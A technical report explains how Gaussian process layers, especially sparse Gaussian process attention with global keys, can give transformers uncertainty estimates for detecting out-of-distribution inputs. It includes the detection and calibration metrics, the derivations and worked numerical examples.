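# Gaussian Process Layers in Transformers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs

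## Unfamiliar inputs, Gaussian processes and attention

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source, or a different set of classes, than the examples a machine-learning model was trained on. Some methods use Gaussian processes, statistical models that return a prediction and a variance for every input. The variance grows as the input moves away from the training data. Researchers have put Gaussian processes into the transformer, the network design behind most language models and many image classifiers, either inside its attention layers or in place of its last layer. They hope that a high variance will identify inputs for which the model's answer is unreliable.

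The need for such a mark comes from the way a classifier produces its output. For an input $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any to "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. The network has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, and if the airplane shares some of them, the output can be "dog" with near certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to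 a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The top digit received an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% when the network misclassified real digits. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

### What counts as out of distribution

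A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and flags the input as OOD if $S(x)\ge\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the classifier's answer. Methods differ in how they compute the score. The user chooses the threshold to balance missed OOD inputs against false alarms.

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and then mix in images from others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, starts with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects but of other classes. Its far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near-OOD images as differing from the training images only in meaning,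 while far-OOD images also differ visibly in style.

The border between near and far OOD is partly a convention. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, counts as near OOD for a digit classifier in *OpenOOD* but as far OOD in the lecture notes of Valdenegro-Toro (2026), *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors to identify, not by meaning. High scores on ImageNet's far-OOD group are therefore partly a result of how the group was chosen.

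A blurred photograph of a dog still belongs to one of the training classes, and a good classifier should still label it correctly. Robustness under shift means staying accurate and well calibrated on such altered inputs, which Zhang and colleagues count as in-distribution. Valdenegro-Toro, however, counts dogs that look very unlike the training dogs as OOD too. This disagreement matters particularly for Gaussian processes, because a variance that grows with distance from the data will probably grow for the blurred dog as well. Whether that is a success or a false alarm depends on the user's task.

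### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed: a low top probability suggests an OOD input, so the OOD score is one minus that probability. Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution,

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y=k\mid x)\,\log p(y=k\mid x),$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely.

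Both scores discard something. If one adds the same constant to every logit, the softmax output does not change at all; in the words of *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), it "normalizes away absolute logit magnitude". The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that magnitude:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Higher energy suggests an OOD input. Consider a three-class network that produces the logits (10, 5, 5) for one input and (5, 0, 0) for another. Both inputs have a top probability of 0.987 and an entropy of 0.08, but their energies are −10.01 and −5.01. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The log of the top probability equals $E(x)+f_{\max}(x)$, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit.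 Familiar inputs tend to have a lower $E$ and a higher $f_{\max}$, so the two signals partly cancel in the sum.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This is harder to accept as a general rule. The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it does not by itself fix their overall level, which affects the energy. If familiar inputs end up with large logits, that comes from how networks tend to train, and the loss does not guarantee it.

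Other scores use the network's internal features, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest training example. This report discusses them later as alternatives to the Gaussian process.

### Measures of detection and of calibration

The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in-distribution inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four in-distribution scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.3 is higher than two. The OOD score is therefore higher in 9 of the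 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in this example would not change it.

A deployed detector needs a fixed threshold, so its performance at that point on the curve matters more than the area under the curve. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts three of the four in-distribution inputs and one in three OOD inputs, which gives a false positive rate of 33% at 75% acceptance. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues use this definition of FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers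 use the same definition.

The ranking of two detection methods can also depend on the evaluation metric. On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues found that switching from the top probability to energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. AUPR depends on the mix of inputs, since a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of inputs in the positive class. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared MNIST digits with all their OOD datasets pooled together, the same scores gave an AUPR of 98% with OOD inputs as the positive class, where chance was 80%, and 76% with the digits as the positive class, where chance was 20%. The 76% is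 arguably the more impressive result.

Two more measures judge the probabilities themselves, and they make sense only for inputs that have a correct label among the classes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $y_i$ is the true label. A probability of 0.9 on the right class costs 0.11, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and in expectation only the true probabilities minimise the total. Calibration is the narrower requirement that stated confidence match actual accuracy: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error (ECE),

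$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. If 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 include 80 correct ones, and another 100 at confidence 0.6 include 60, the ECE is half of 0.10 plus half of zero, or 0.05.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at detecting OOD inputs. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every input. Its ECE is zero, but because its confidence never varies, its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.5, the same as chance. The noise experiment on MNIST shows that a poorly calibrated classifier can still detect OOD inputs well. Its mean confidence on pure noise was 91%, which is far too high, but real digits mostly scored higher still, and the top probability separated digits from noise with an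 AUROC of 90%.

Calibration can also be improved with very little computation. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while a 5-layer network from an older generation was nearly calibrated. On most datasets, they could correct much of the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Any more elaborate calibration method has to compete with this baseline.

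### Gaussian processes

A prediction can have high entropy for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, which remains ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, and more data would reduce it. With several plausible models, such as networks trained from different random starting points, the entropy of their averaged prediction splits into the average of their separate entropies (the aleatoric part) and a remainder that measures how much they disagree (the epistemic part). If two models both assign 50% to each of two classes, the entropy of the average is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead assigns 100% to the first class and the other assigns 100% to the second, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the entropy is now all epistemic.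 ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes are in-distribution but have ambiguous labels. Li and colleagues found that the usual logit scores, which mix the two kinds of uncertainty, distinguished these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A Gaussian process (GP) offers a variance that reflects lack of data alone. Formally, a GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, and so expresses how similar the two inputs are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

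$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

whose length-scale $\ell$ sets how far similarity reaches.

Now suppose one observes $n$ values $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Write $K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x_*$. With a prior mean of zero, conditioning on the data gives a Gaussian for the function's value at $x_*$. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, state its mean and variance in the standard form:

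$$m(x_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed values, with weights that depend on similarity. The posterior variance is the prior variance $k(x_*,x_*)$ minus the part explained by the data. It depends on the positions of the data, the kernel and the noise level, but not on the observed values $y$.

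For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the length-scale is 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and the only observation is $y=2$ at position 0. Then the matrix $K+\sigma^2 I$ is the number 1.1, and the variance at distance $r$ from the observation is $1-e^{-r^2}/1.1$.

| Distance from the observation | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
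| 1 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At the observation, a little variance remains because of the noise. Further from it, the mean returns to zero and the variance rises to its prior value of 1, which is desirable in an OOD score.

As an input moves away from the training data, its variance quickly rises to the prior value and can never exceed it. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, an input at distance 5 and an input at distance 50 both receive a variance of exactly 1, so the variance cannot rank two very distant inputs against each other. This need not hurt detection as long as familiar inputs stay well below the prior value, but it hurts badly if they do not. For example, if inputs have 100 independent features of unit variance, two random inputs lie about 14 apart. With a length-scale of 1, a familiar test input will then typically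 get a variance of 1, just as a foreign one does. With a length-scale of 14, the variance for a typical pair is about 0.67. Distance from the data is always measured in units of the length-scale and in the space the kernel works on, which inside a neural network is a space of learned features, not pixels.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score: uncertainty about a model's parameters shrinks towards zero as training data grows, even though OOD inputs still exist. They fitted a Bayesian last layer (one that keeps a distribution over its weights) to fixed image features for three classes. Detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of an ordinary network. The one-point example suggests that an exact GP can avoid most of this problem. A thousand repeated observations at 0 would reduce the variance there to 0.0001 but leave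 the variance at distance 3 at 0.9999. The collapse comes from having a fixed, finite set of weights, as do some GP approximations that need less computation.

### Making a Gaussian process affordable

Exact GP inference requires inverting $K+\sigma^2 I$, or an equivalent factorisation. Standard methods for this take a number of steps proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which take up about 10 gigabytes, and $n^3$ is roughly $10^{14}$. Classification is also difficult because the formulas above assume real-valued observations with Gaussian noise. Class labels are discrete, so the posterior has no closed form and must be approximated even when the dataset is small.

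A sparse GP summarises the data through $M$ inducing points, with $M$ much smaller than $n$. These are locations $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_M)$, usually learned, and the method gives the function's values there a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$. Training adjusts $\mu$, $S$ and the kernel to fit the labels, with a penalty for straying from the prior. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, give the resulting predictions, where $K_{ZZ}$ holds the kernel values among the inducing points and $k_Z$ those between them and $x_*$:

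$$m(x_*)=k_Z^{\top}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu$$

$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)+k_Z^{\top}K_{ZZ}^{-1}(S-K_{ZZ})K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z$$

Only the small matrix $K_{ZZ}$ needs inverting, which reduces the computation from order $n^3$ to order $nM^2+M^3$. With 100 inducing points for 50,000 images, that is about 250,000 times less work. But the variance formula contains the inducing points and not the data. If no inducing point lies near a cluster of training examples, $k_Z$ is close to zero there and the variance returns to its prior value, so familiar inputs are mistaken for unfamiliar ones.

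Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead. Any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference $x-x'$ is, up to scale, the average of $\cos(\omega^{\top}(x-x'))$ over frequencies $\omega$ drawn from some probability distribution. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, this distribution is a standard Gaussian. The method draws $M/2$ frequencies from the distribution and maps each input to a vector $\phi(x)$ of the $M$ numbers $\cos(\omega^{\top}x)$ and $\sin(\omega^{\top}x)$, scaled by $\sqrt{2/M}$. Since $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, the dot product $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$ is an average of $M/2$ cosines, and it approaches the kernel value as $M$ grows. With these features, the GP becomes a linear model with $M$ random weights. The Woodbury identity then replaces the $n\times n$ inverse with an $M\times M$ one, so the computation takes on the order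 of $nM^2$ operations.

This approximation has its own weakness as an OOD score. A model with $M$ weights has only $M$ unknowns, so enough varied data will determine them all, and the variance will then be low everywhere, even far from the data. Li and colleagues' objection applies to this finite-weight case.

### Scaled dot-product attention

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small patches of an image, with one vector for each token. Its attention layers let information pass between them. From the $L$ token vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, an attention layer computes three matrices with learned weights: queries $Q=XW_Q$, keys $K=XW_K$ and values $V=XW_V$. (The letter $K$ now stands for keys, as is usual in this literature.) The output is

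$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector and the softmax works on each row separately.

For each token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key in the sequence, including its own, and divides by $\sqrt d$ so that the scores do not grow with the dimension of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. With three tokens and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weight matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ, the score of the first token's query against the second token's key need not equal the score of the second token's query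 against the first token's key, whereas a kernel must be symmetric.

Like the softmax at the end of a classifier, the softmax in attention doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar. Its weights sum to one even when the query matches none of the keys, and the output is a single vector with no variance. The posterior mean of a GP is also a similarity-weighted sum of observed values, but it comes with a variance. Chen and Li used this resemblance to build an attention layer.

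## Attention as the mean of a sparse Gaussian process

In sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), Chen and Li replace the softmax weights in each attention head with a matrix of kernel values, and the head outputs a Gaussian with a mean and a variance instead of a single vector. They derived two versions. The first follows almost directly from the resemblance between attention and the mean of a Gaussian process, but it is slow, fits the training data poorly, and has a variance that does not measure distance from the training data. The second adds a set of learned keys that all inputs share.

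### From softmax weights to kernel weights

The derivation starts from a reformulation by Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*. They observed that attention is a kernel smoother, a statistical method that estimates a value at one point by averaging the values at other points, with a kernel supplying the weights. For a query $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the output is

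$$\sum_{j}\frac{k(q_i,k_j)}{\sum_{j'}k(q_i,k_{j'})}\,v_j .$$

With the exponential kernel $k(q,k)=\exp(q^{\top}k/\sqrt d)$, this is exactly softmax attention. Tsai and colleagues compared several kernels on German-to-English translation and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. Training with a plain dot product never converged, which they attributed to its negative scores. The exponential and squared-exponential kernels performed almost equally well. In translation, they scored 33.98 and 34.26 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In word prediction, their perplexity, a measure of error, was 24.10 and 24.13. A designer can therefore choose the kernel for its statistical properties without losing much accuracy, at least on these tasks.

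SGPA also drops the denominator. Each row of the softmax matrix has its own denominator, so the matrix is not symmetric even when the kernel is. Write $\mathcal{K}_{AB}$ for the matrix of kernel values between the rows of $A$ and the rows of $B$. The head's output is then simply

$$\mathcal{K}_{QK}V .$$

Kernel attention computes a weighted sum of the values, whereas softmax attention computes a weighted average. If an image has a hundred nearly identical patches of sky, kernel attention adds up their values instead of averaging them, so the size of the output depends partly on how repetitive the input is.

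### Why queries and keys share a projection

A kernel can serve as the covariance of a GP only if it is symmetric and positive semi-definite. It must be symmetric because the covariance of $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ equals the covariance of $f(x')$ with $f(x)$. Positive semi-definite means that no weighted sum of function values has a negative variance. For example, if two function values each had variance 1 and their covariance were 2, their difference would have variance $1+1-4=-2$, which is impossible.

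Ordinary attention meets neither requirement. According to *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021), dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric, indefinite kernel. The asymmetry comes from the separate matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Chen and Li therefore use one matrix for both, which makes the similarity of token $i$ to token $j$ equal to that of $j$ to $i$.

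Mahfoozi and colleagues point out that the restriction makes the layer less expressive, but experiments by Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss can be small. Sharing the projection in the exponential kernel slightly worsened BLEU, from 33.98 to 33.78, and slightly improved perplexity, from 24.10 to 24.01. The word-prediction model still used an asymmetric kernel for word positions. However, a design with symmetric kernels for both content and position reached a BLEU of 34.71 and a perplexity of 24.28, with a third fewer attention weights than the best asymmetric design for word prediction. All these models kept the softmax-style denominator, so they don't test everything SGPA changes.

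Whether queries and keys must share a projection depends on the GP's input. If the GP is a function of the token, each token must have one location, so the projections must match. If the GP is instead defined on the projected space, a token can have one location as a query and another as a key. The kernel on that space would still be symmetric, and the formulas below would still give valid variances. Later attention designs recover asymmetry in a different way.

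### Matching the two formulas

The mean of a sparse GP, for a whole set of inputs $X$ with inducing points $Z$, is

$$\mathcal{K}_{XZ}\,\mathcal{K}_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ holds the mean function values at the inducing points. Now put the queries $Q$ in the place of the inputs and the keys $K$ in the place of the inducing points. The mean becomes $\mathcal{K}_{QK}\,(\mathcal{K}_{KK}^{-1}\mu)$. If a column $v$ of the value matrix stands for the product in parentheses, the expression is $\mathcal{K}_{QK}\,v$, which is one column of kernel attention.

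The layer never has to compute $\mu$, because the network produces $v$ from the tokens as in ordinary attention, and $v$ determines $\mu=\mathcal{K}_{KK}v$. A head with 32 output coordinates contains 32 GPs, which share their kernel and keys but have separate values. These values are not observations, unlike in another reading of GP attention that Mahfoozi and colleagues describe, where the keys are training inputs and the values are noisy measurements at those inputs. The mean in that reading keeps a matrix inverse. In both cases, the network produces the "data" from the input it is processing, and the true labels enter only through the loss.

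Once the mean matches, the sparse GP formula supplies the covariance of the outputs:

$$\Sigma=\mathcal{K}_{QQ}+\mathcal{K}_{QK}\mathcal{K}_{KK}^{-1}(S-\mathcal{K}_{KK})\mathcal{K}_{KK}^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{KQ},$$

where $S$ is the covariance that the approximation assigns to the function values at the keys. This is the standard version of SGPA.

In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same tokens, so they are the same vectors, $Q=K$, if they share a projection. All the kernel matrices in the covariance formula are then equal, the inverses cancel, and the covariance reduces to $\Sigma=S$. Every token, however unusual, is at distance zero from its own key, which is an inducing point. The kernel therefore cannot make the variance grow for unfamiliar tokens, and any such growth would have to come from the way $S$ is produced. For detecting OOD inputs, this seems a worse defect than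 the amount of computation required.

The layer also requires a lot of computation. A sequence of $L$ tokens has $L$ inducing points, so the layer must invert an $L\times L$ matrix for every head and every input, which takes on the order of $L^3$ steps. A CIFAR-10 image cut into patches of two by two pixels has 256 tokens, so $L^3$ is about 17 million. If two tokens have nearly the same key, two rows of $\mathcal{K}_{KK}$ are also nearly the same, and the inverse becomes numerically unstable unless one adds a small constant to the diagonal. Finally, the standard version underfits. Chen and Li measured an accuracy of 0.64 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.78 for the version with global keys.

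### Global keys

*Orthogonally Decoupled Variational Gaussian Processes* (Salimbeni, Boots and colleagues, 2018) provides the remedy. Most of the computation in a sparse GP goes into the covariance. The mean is a sum with one term for each inducing point, so the time to compute it can grow linearly with the number of points, whereas the covariance requires an inverse that takes time proportional to the cube of that number. An earlier method by Cheng and Boots therefore gave the mean a large set of inducing points and the covariance a small one, but it trained slowly and could end up worse than an ordinary sparse GP.

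Including the small set in the mean as well prevents that worst case, but both sets can then represent the same part of the mean, so adjusting one disturbs the other. Salimbeni and colleagues removed this overlap by subtracting from the large set's contribution everything the small set can already represent, which makes training converge faster. They also proved that, for certain likelihoods, the training problem is strictly convex in the parameters of the approximation. That guarantee does not carry over to SGPA, which also learns the kernel's inputs through many layers.

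In SGPA, the small set is $G$, a group of $M$ learned vectors in each head that are the same for every input. Chen and Li call them global keys. The large set consists of the sequence's own keys $K$, which the network computes afresh for each input. With $v_K$ for the values that belong to the sequence's keys and $v_G$ for those that belong to the global keys, the mean and covariance are

$$m=\mathcal{K}_{QK}v_K-\mathcal{K}_{QG}\mathcal{K}_{GG}^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{GK}v_K+\mathcal{K}_{QG}v_G$$

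$$\Sigma=\mathcal{K}_{QQ}+\mathcal{K}_{QG}\mathcal{K}_{GG}^{-1}(S_G-\mathcal{K}_{GG})\mathcal{K}_{GG}^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{GQ}.$$

The first term of the mean is kernel attention as before. The second subtracts the part that the global keys can represent, and the third adds a contribution from the global keys. Only an $M\times M$ matrix has to be inverted, which takes on the order of $M^3$ operations, or about 4,000 with 16 global keys. Because the global keys do not depend on the input, the same inverse can be used for a whole batch. The matrix $\mathcal{K}_{QK}$ still has $L^2$ entries, so the total computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

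The covariance no longer includes the sequence's own keys. A token's variance now depends on how far its query lies from locations learned during training and fixed afterwards. An OOD detector needs this kind of distance, which the standard version lacks.

As an example, suppose a head has a single global key at 0, a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and a variational variance $S_G$ of 0.2. The kernel value of the global key with itself is 1. A query at distance $r$ from the global key has the kernel value $\kappa=e^{-r^2/2}$ with it, and the variance there is $1+\kappa^2(0.2-1)=1-0.8\kappa^2$. If the input has only one token, the token's query equals its key, and the mean is $(1-\kappa^2)\,v_K+\kappa\,v_G$.

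| Distance from the global key | Kernel value | Weight of the token's own value in the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance behaves as in an exact GP, but the mean does not return to zero far from the global keys. The token's own value gets its full weight there, so the mean is whatever the network computed from the unfamiliar token.

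How well this variance tracks familiarity depends on where the global keys are, and training need not spread them evenly over the data. *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Jafrasteh, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) notes that the inducing points of sparse GPs often settle in regions where the modelled function changes. In a classifier, such regions probably include the borders between classes. A familiar token far from any border could then be far from every global key and get a high variance. The number of keys also matters, because a head with 16 global keys in 32 dimensions cannot have one near every kind of familiar token unless the network first gathers those tokens into a few clusters.

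In the method of Jafrasteh and colleagues, a neural network produces the inducing points for each input, along with the mean and covariance at those points. This greatly reduces the number of inducing points without harming predictions. But the network can place an inducing point next to an out-of-distribution input and give that point a low variance. SGPA has the same risk for the mean, where the sequence's own keys serve as input-dependent inducing points, but avoids it for the covariance.

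The decoupled version may not have fully fixed the underfitting. Mahfoozi and colleagues, who propose a competing method, compared SGPA with 16 inducing points to ordinary attention in the same small transformer. On CIFAR-10, SGPA reached an accuracy of 0.665, against 0.715 for ordinary attention. The gap was similar on images of house numbers and absent on clothing images, and SGPA was slightly ahead on three text datasets. On CIFAR-10, SGPA had a lower calibration error (0.025 against 0.065) but a higher negative log-likelihood (0.95 against 0.84), so its better calibration did not make up for the lost accuracy.

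### Sampling from layer to layer

A transformer has several attention layers, and the output of one is the input of the next. If the first layer's output is a Gaussian instead of a vector, the second layer's queries and keys are random too, and no simple formula gives the distribution of the final answer. SGPA samples instead. In each head, it computes the mean and covariance of the outputs, then draws one output at random. For a single token and coordinate, the draw is

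$$\hat f=m+\sqrt{\Sigma}\,\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian. The model joins the sampled outputs of all heads, passes them through the usual feed-forward network and hands the result to the next attention layer. Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise allows training to adjust $m$ and $\Sigma$ by gradient descent. To make a prediction, the model repeats the whole pass several times and averages the class probabilities. Mahfoozi and colleagues used ten passes per input for SGPA at test time and one during training.

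A deep Gaussian process is a composition of GPs in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. SGPA borrows its sampling scheme from work on these models. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Salimbeni and Deisenroth, 2017) criticizes earlier training methods for treating the layers as independent, which tends to make the variance too small. Sampling through the layers keeps the dependence between them, because an unusual value drawn in the first layer affects every later layer.

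A transformer does not fit the deep GP model perfectly. In Salimbeni and Deisenroth's model, the final output for one data point depends only on that data point's values in the earlier layers, so they can draw each value with its own independent noise. In a transformer, this holds if a data point is a whole sequence but not if it is a single token, because each token's output depends on the keys of all the others. A faithful sample would therefore draw all tokens of a sequence jointly, with the correlations in $\Sigma$. In decoder models, which generate text, the positions also no longer share one posterior mean function, because each token may attend only to those before it and each position therefore has a different set of keys.

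Salimbeni and Deisenroth also advise against a prior mean of zero in the inner layers of a deep GP, because each layer then tends to map many different inputs to the same output. They instead add a linear function of each layer's input to that layer's output. Transformers normally do this already, since each block adds its input to the output of its attention layer. The SGPA models that Mahfoozi and colleagues trained did this too.

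### The training objective

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels. For one training example with label $y$, in a transformer with $B$ attention layers, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y\mid F^{B})\bigr]-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{b,h}\bigr],$$

where $F^{B}$ is the sampled output of the last layer and the expectations are over the random draws. The first term rewards correct predictions despite the noise. The penalty $D_{b,h}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the approximate posterior and the prior in head $h$ of layer $b$. Using the orthogonal form of Salimbeni and colleagues, each output coordinate contributes

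$$\tfrac12 v_K^{\top}\bigl(\mathcal{K}_{KK}-\mathcal{K}_{KG}\mathcal{K}_{GG}^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{GK}\bigr)v_K+\tfrac12\Bigl[v_G^{\top}\mathcal{K}_{GG}v_G+\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal{K}_{GG}^{-1}S_G)-\log\frac{|S_G|}{|\mathcal{K}_{GG}|}-M\Bigr].$$

The first part of the penalty discourages large values at the sequence's own keys, but counts only the portion of those values that the global keys cannot represent. The second part discourages large global values and keeps $S_G$ close to the prior covariance. In the one-key example, reducing the variance at the global key from 1 to 0.2 adds $\tfrac12(0.2-\log 0.2-1)=0.40$ to the penalty, and reducing it to 0.01 adds 1.81. Training therefore reduces the noise below its prior level only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

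In an exact GP, each nearby observation automatically lowers the variance. SGPA instead lowers its variance where noise would otherwise harm predictions on the training data. If the later layers learn to tolerate the noise, the variance can remain high even for very common inputs. In practice, the penalty can also dominate early in training, so Mahfoozi and colleagues gave it a weight of zero at the start and gradually raised it to one by the halfway point.

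The model is also only partly Bayesian. Each weight in the projection matrices and feed-forward networks has a single learned value rather than a distribution. These weights act as kernel parameters, since they determine which tokens count as similar. Salimbeni and Deisenroth warn that fitting kernel parameters by maximising the probability of the data approximates full Bayesian inference only when there are few of them, and a transformer has a great many. SGPA's variance therefore leaves out uncertainty about whether the learned notion of similarity is right.

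### From the variance to an OOD score

The usual OOD scores are computed from the averaged class probabilities, so the variance in a head affects them only as far as it changes the final predictions. For example, if a two-class network's logits differ by 5, the top class has a probability of 0.993. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to that difference, the prior value in the worked example, lowers the average probability only to 0.989. A token can therefore be as unfamiliar as the kernel can represent and still barely change the score if the mean strongly favors one class.

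The variance also depends on what the head compares. In the first layer of an image model, each query comes from one small patch and its position. A patch of sky from a photograph of an airplane may be just like one from a photograph of a bird, so an image of an unknown class can consist almost entirely of familiar patches. Deeper layers combine information from the whole image, so an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts can lead to a high variance only in those layers.

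### The exponential kernel and the size of the query

The worked example used the squared-exponential kernel, under which every query has the same prior variance. For text, Chen and Li used the exponential kernel, which is closer to ordinary attention. Its prior variance is

$$k(q,q)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

which grows rapidly with the length of the query vector. Setting the scaling factor $\sqrt d$ to 1, one can split the kernel into three factors:

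$$e^{q^{\top}k}=e^{\lVert q\rVert^2/2}\;e^{\lVert k\rVert^2/2}\;e^{-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2}.$$

The last factor is the squared-exponential kernel. The exponential kernel therefore depends on the distance between the two vectors in the same way, but it is also scaled by factors that depend on their lengths.

Suppose a single global key is at 2 on a line and the variational variance there is 20% of the prior variance, as in the previous example.

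| Query | Distance from the global key | Prior variance | Posterior variance | Posterior as a share of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 8,103 | 5,718 | 0.71 |

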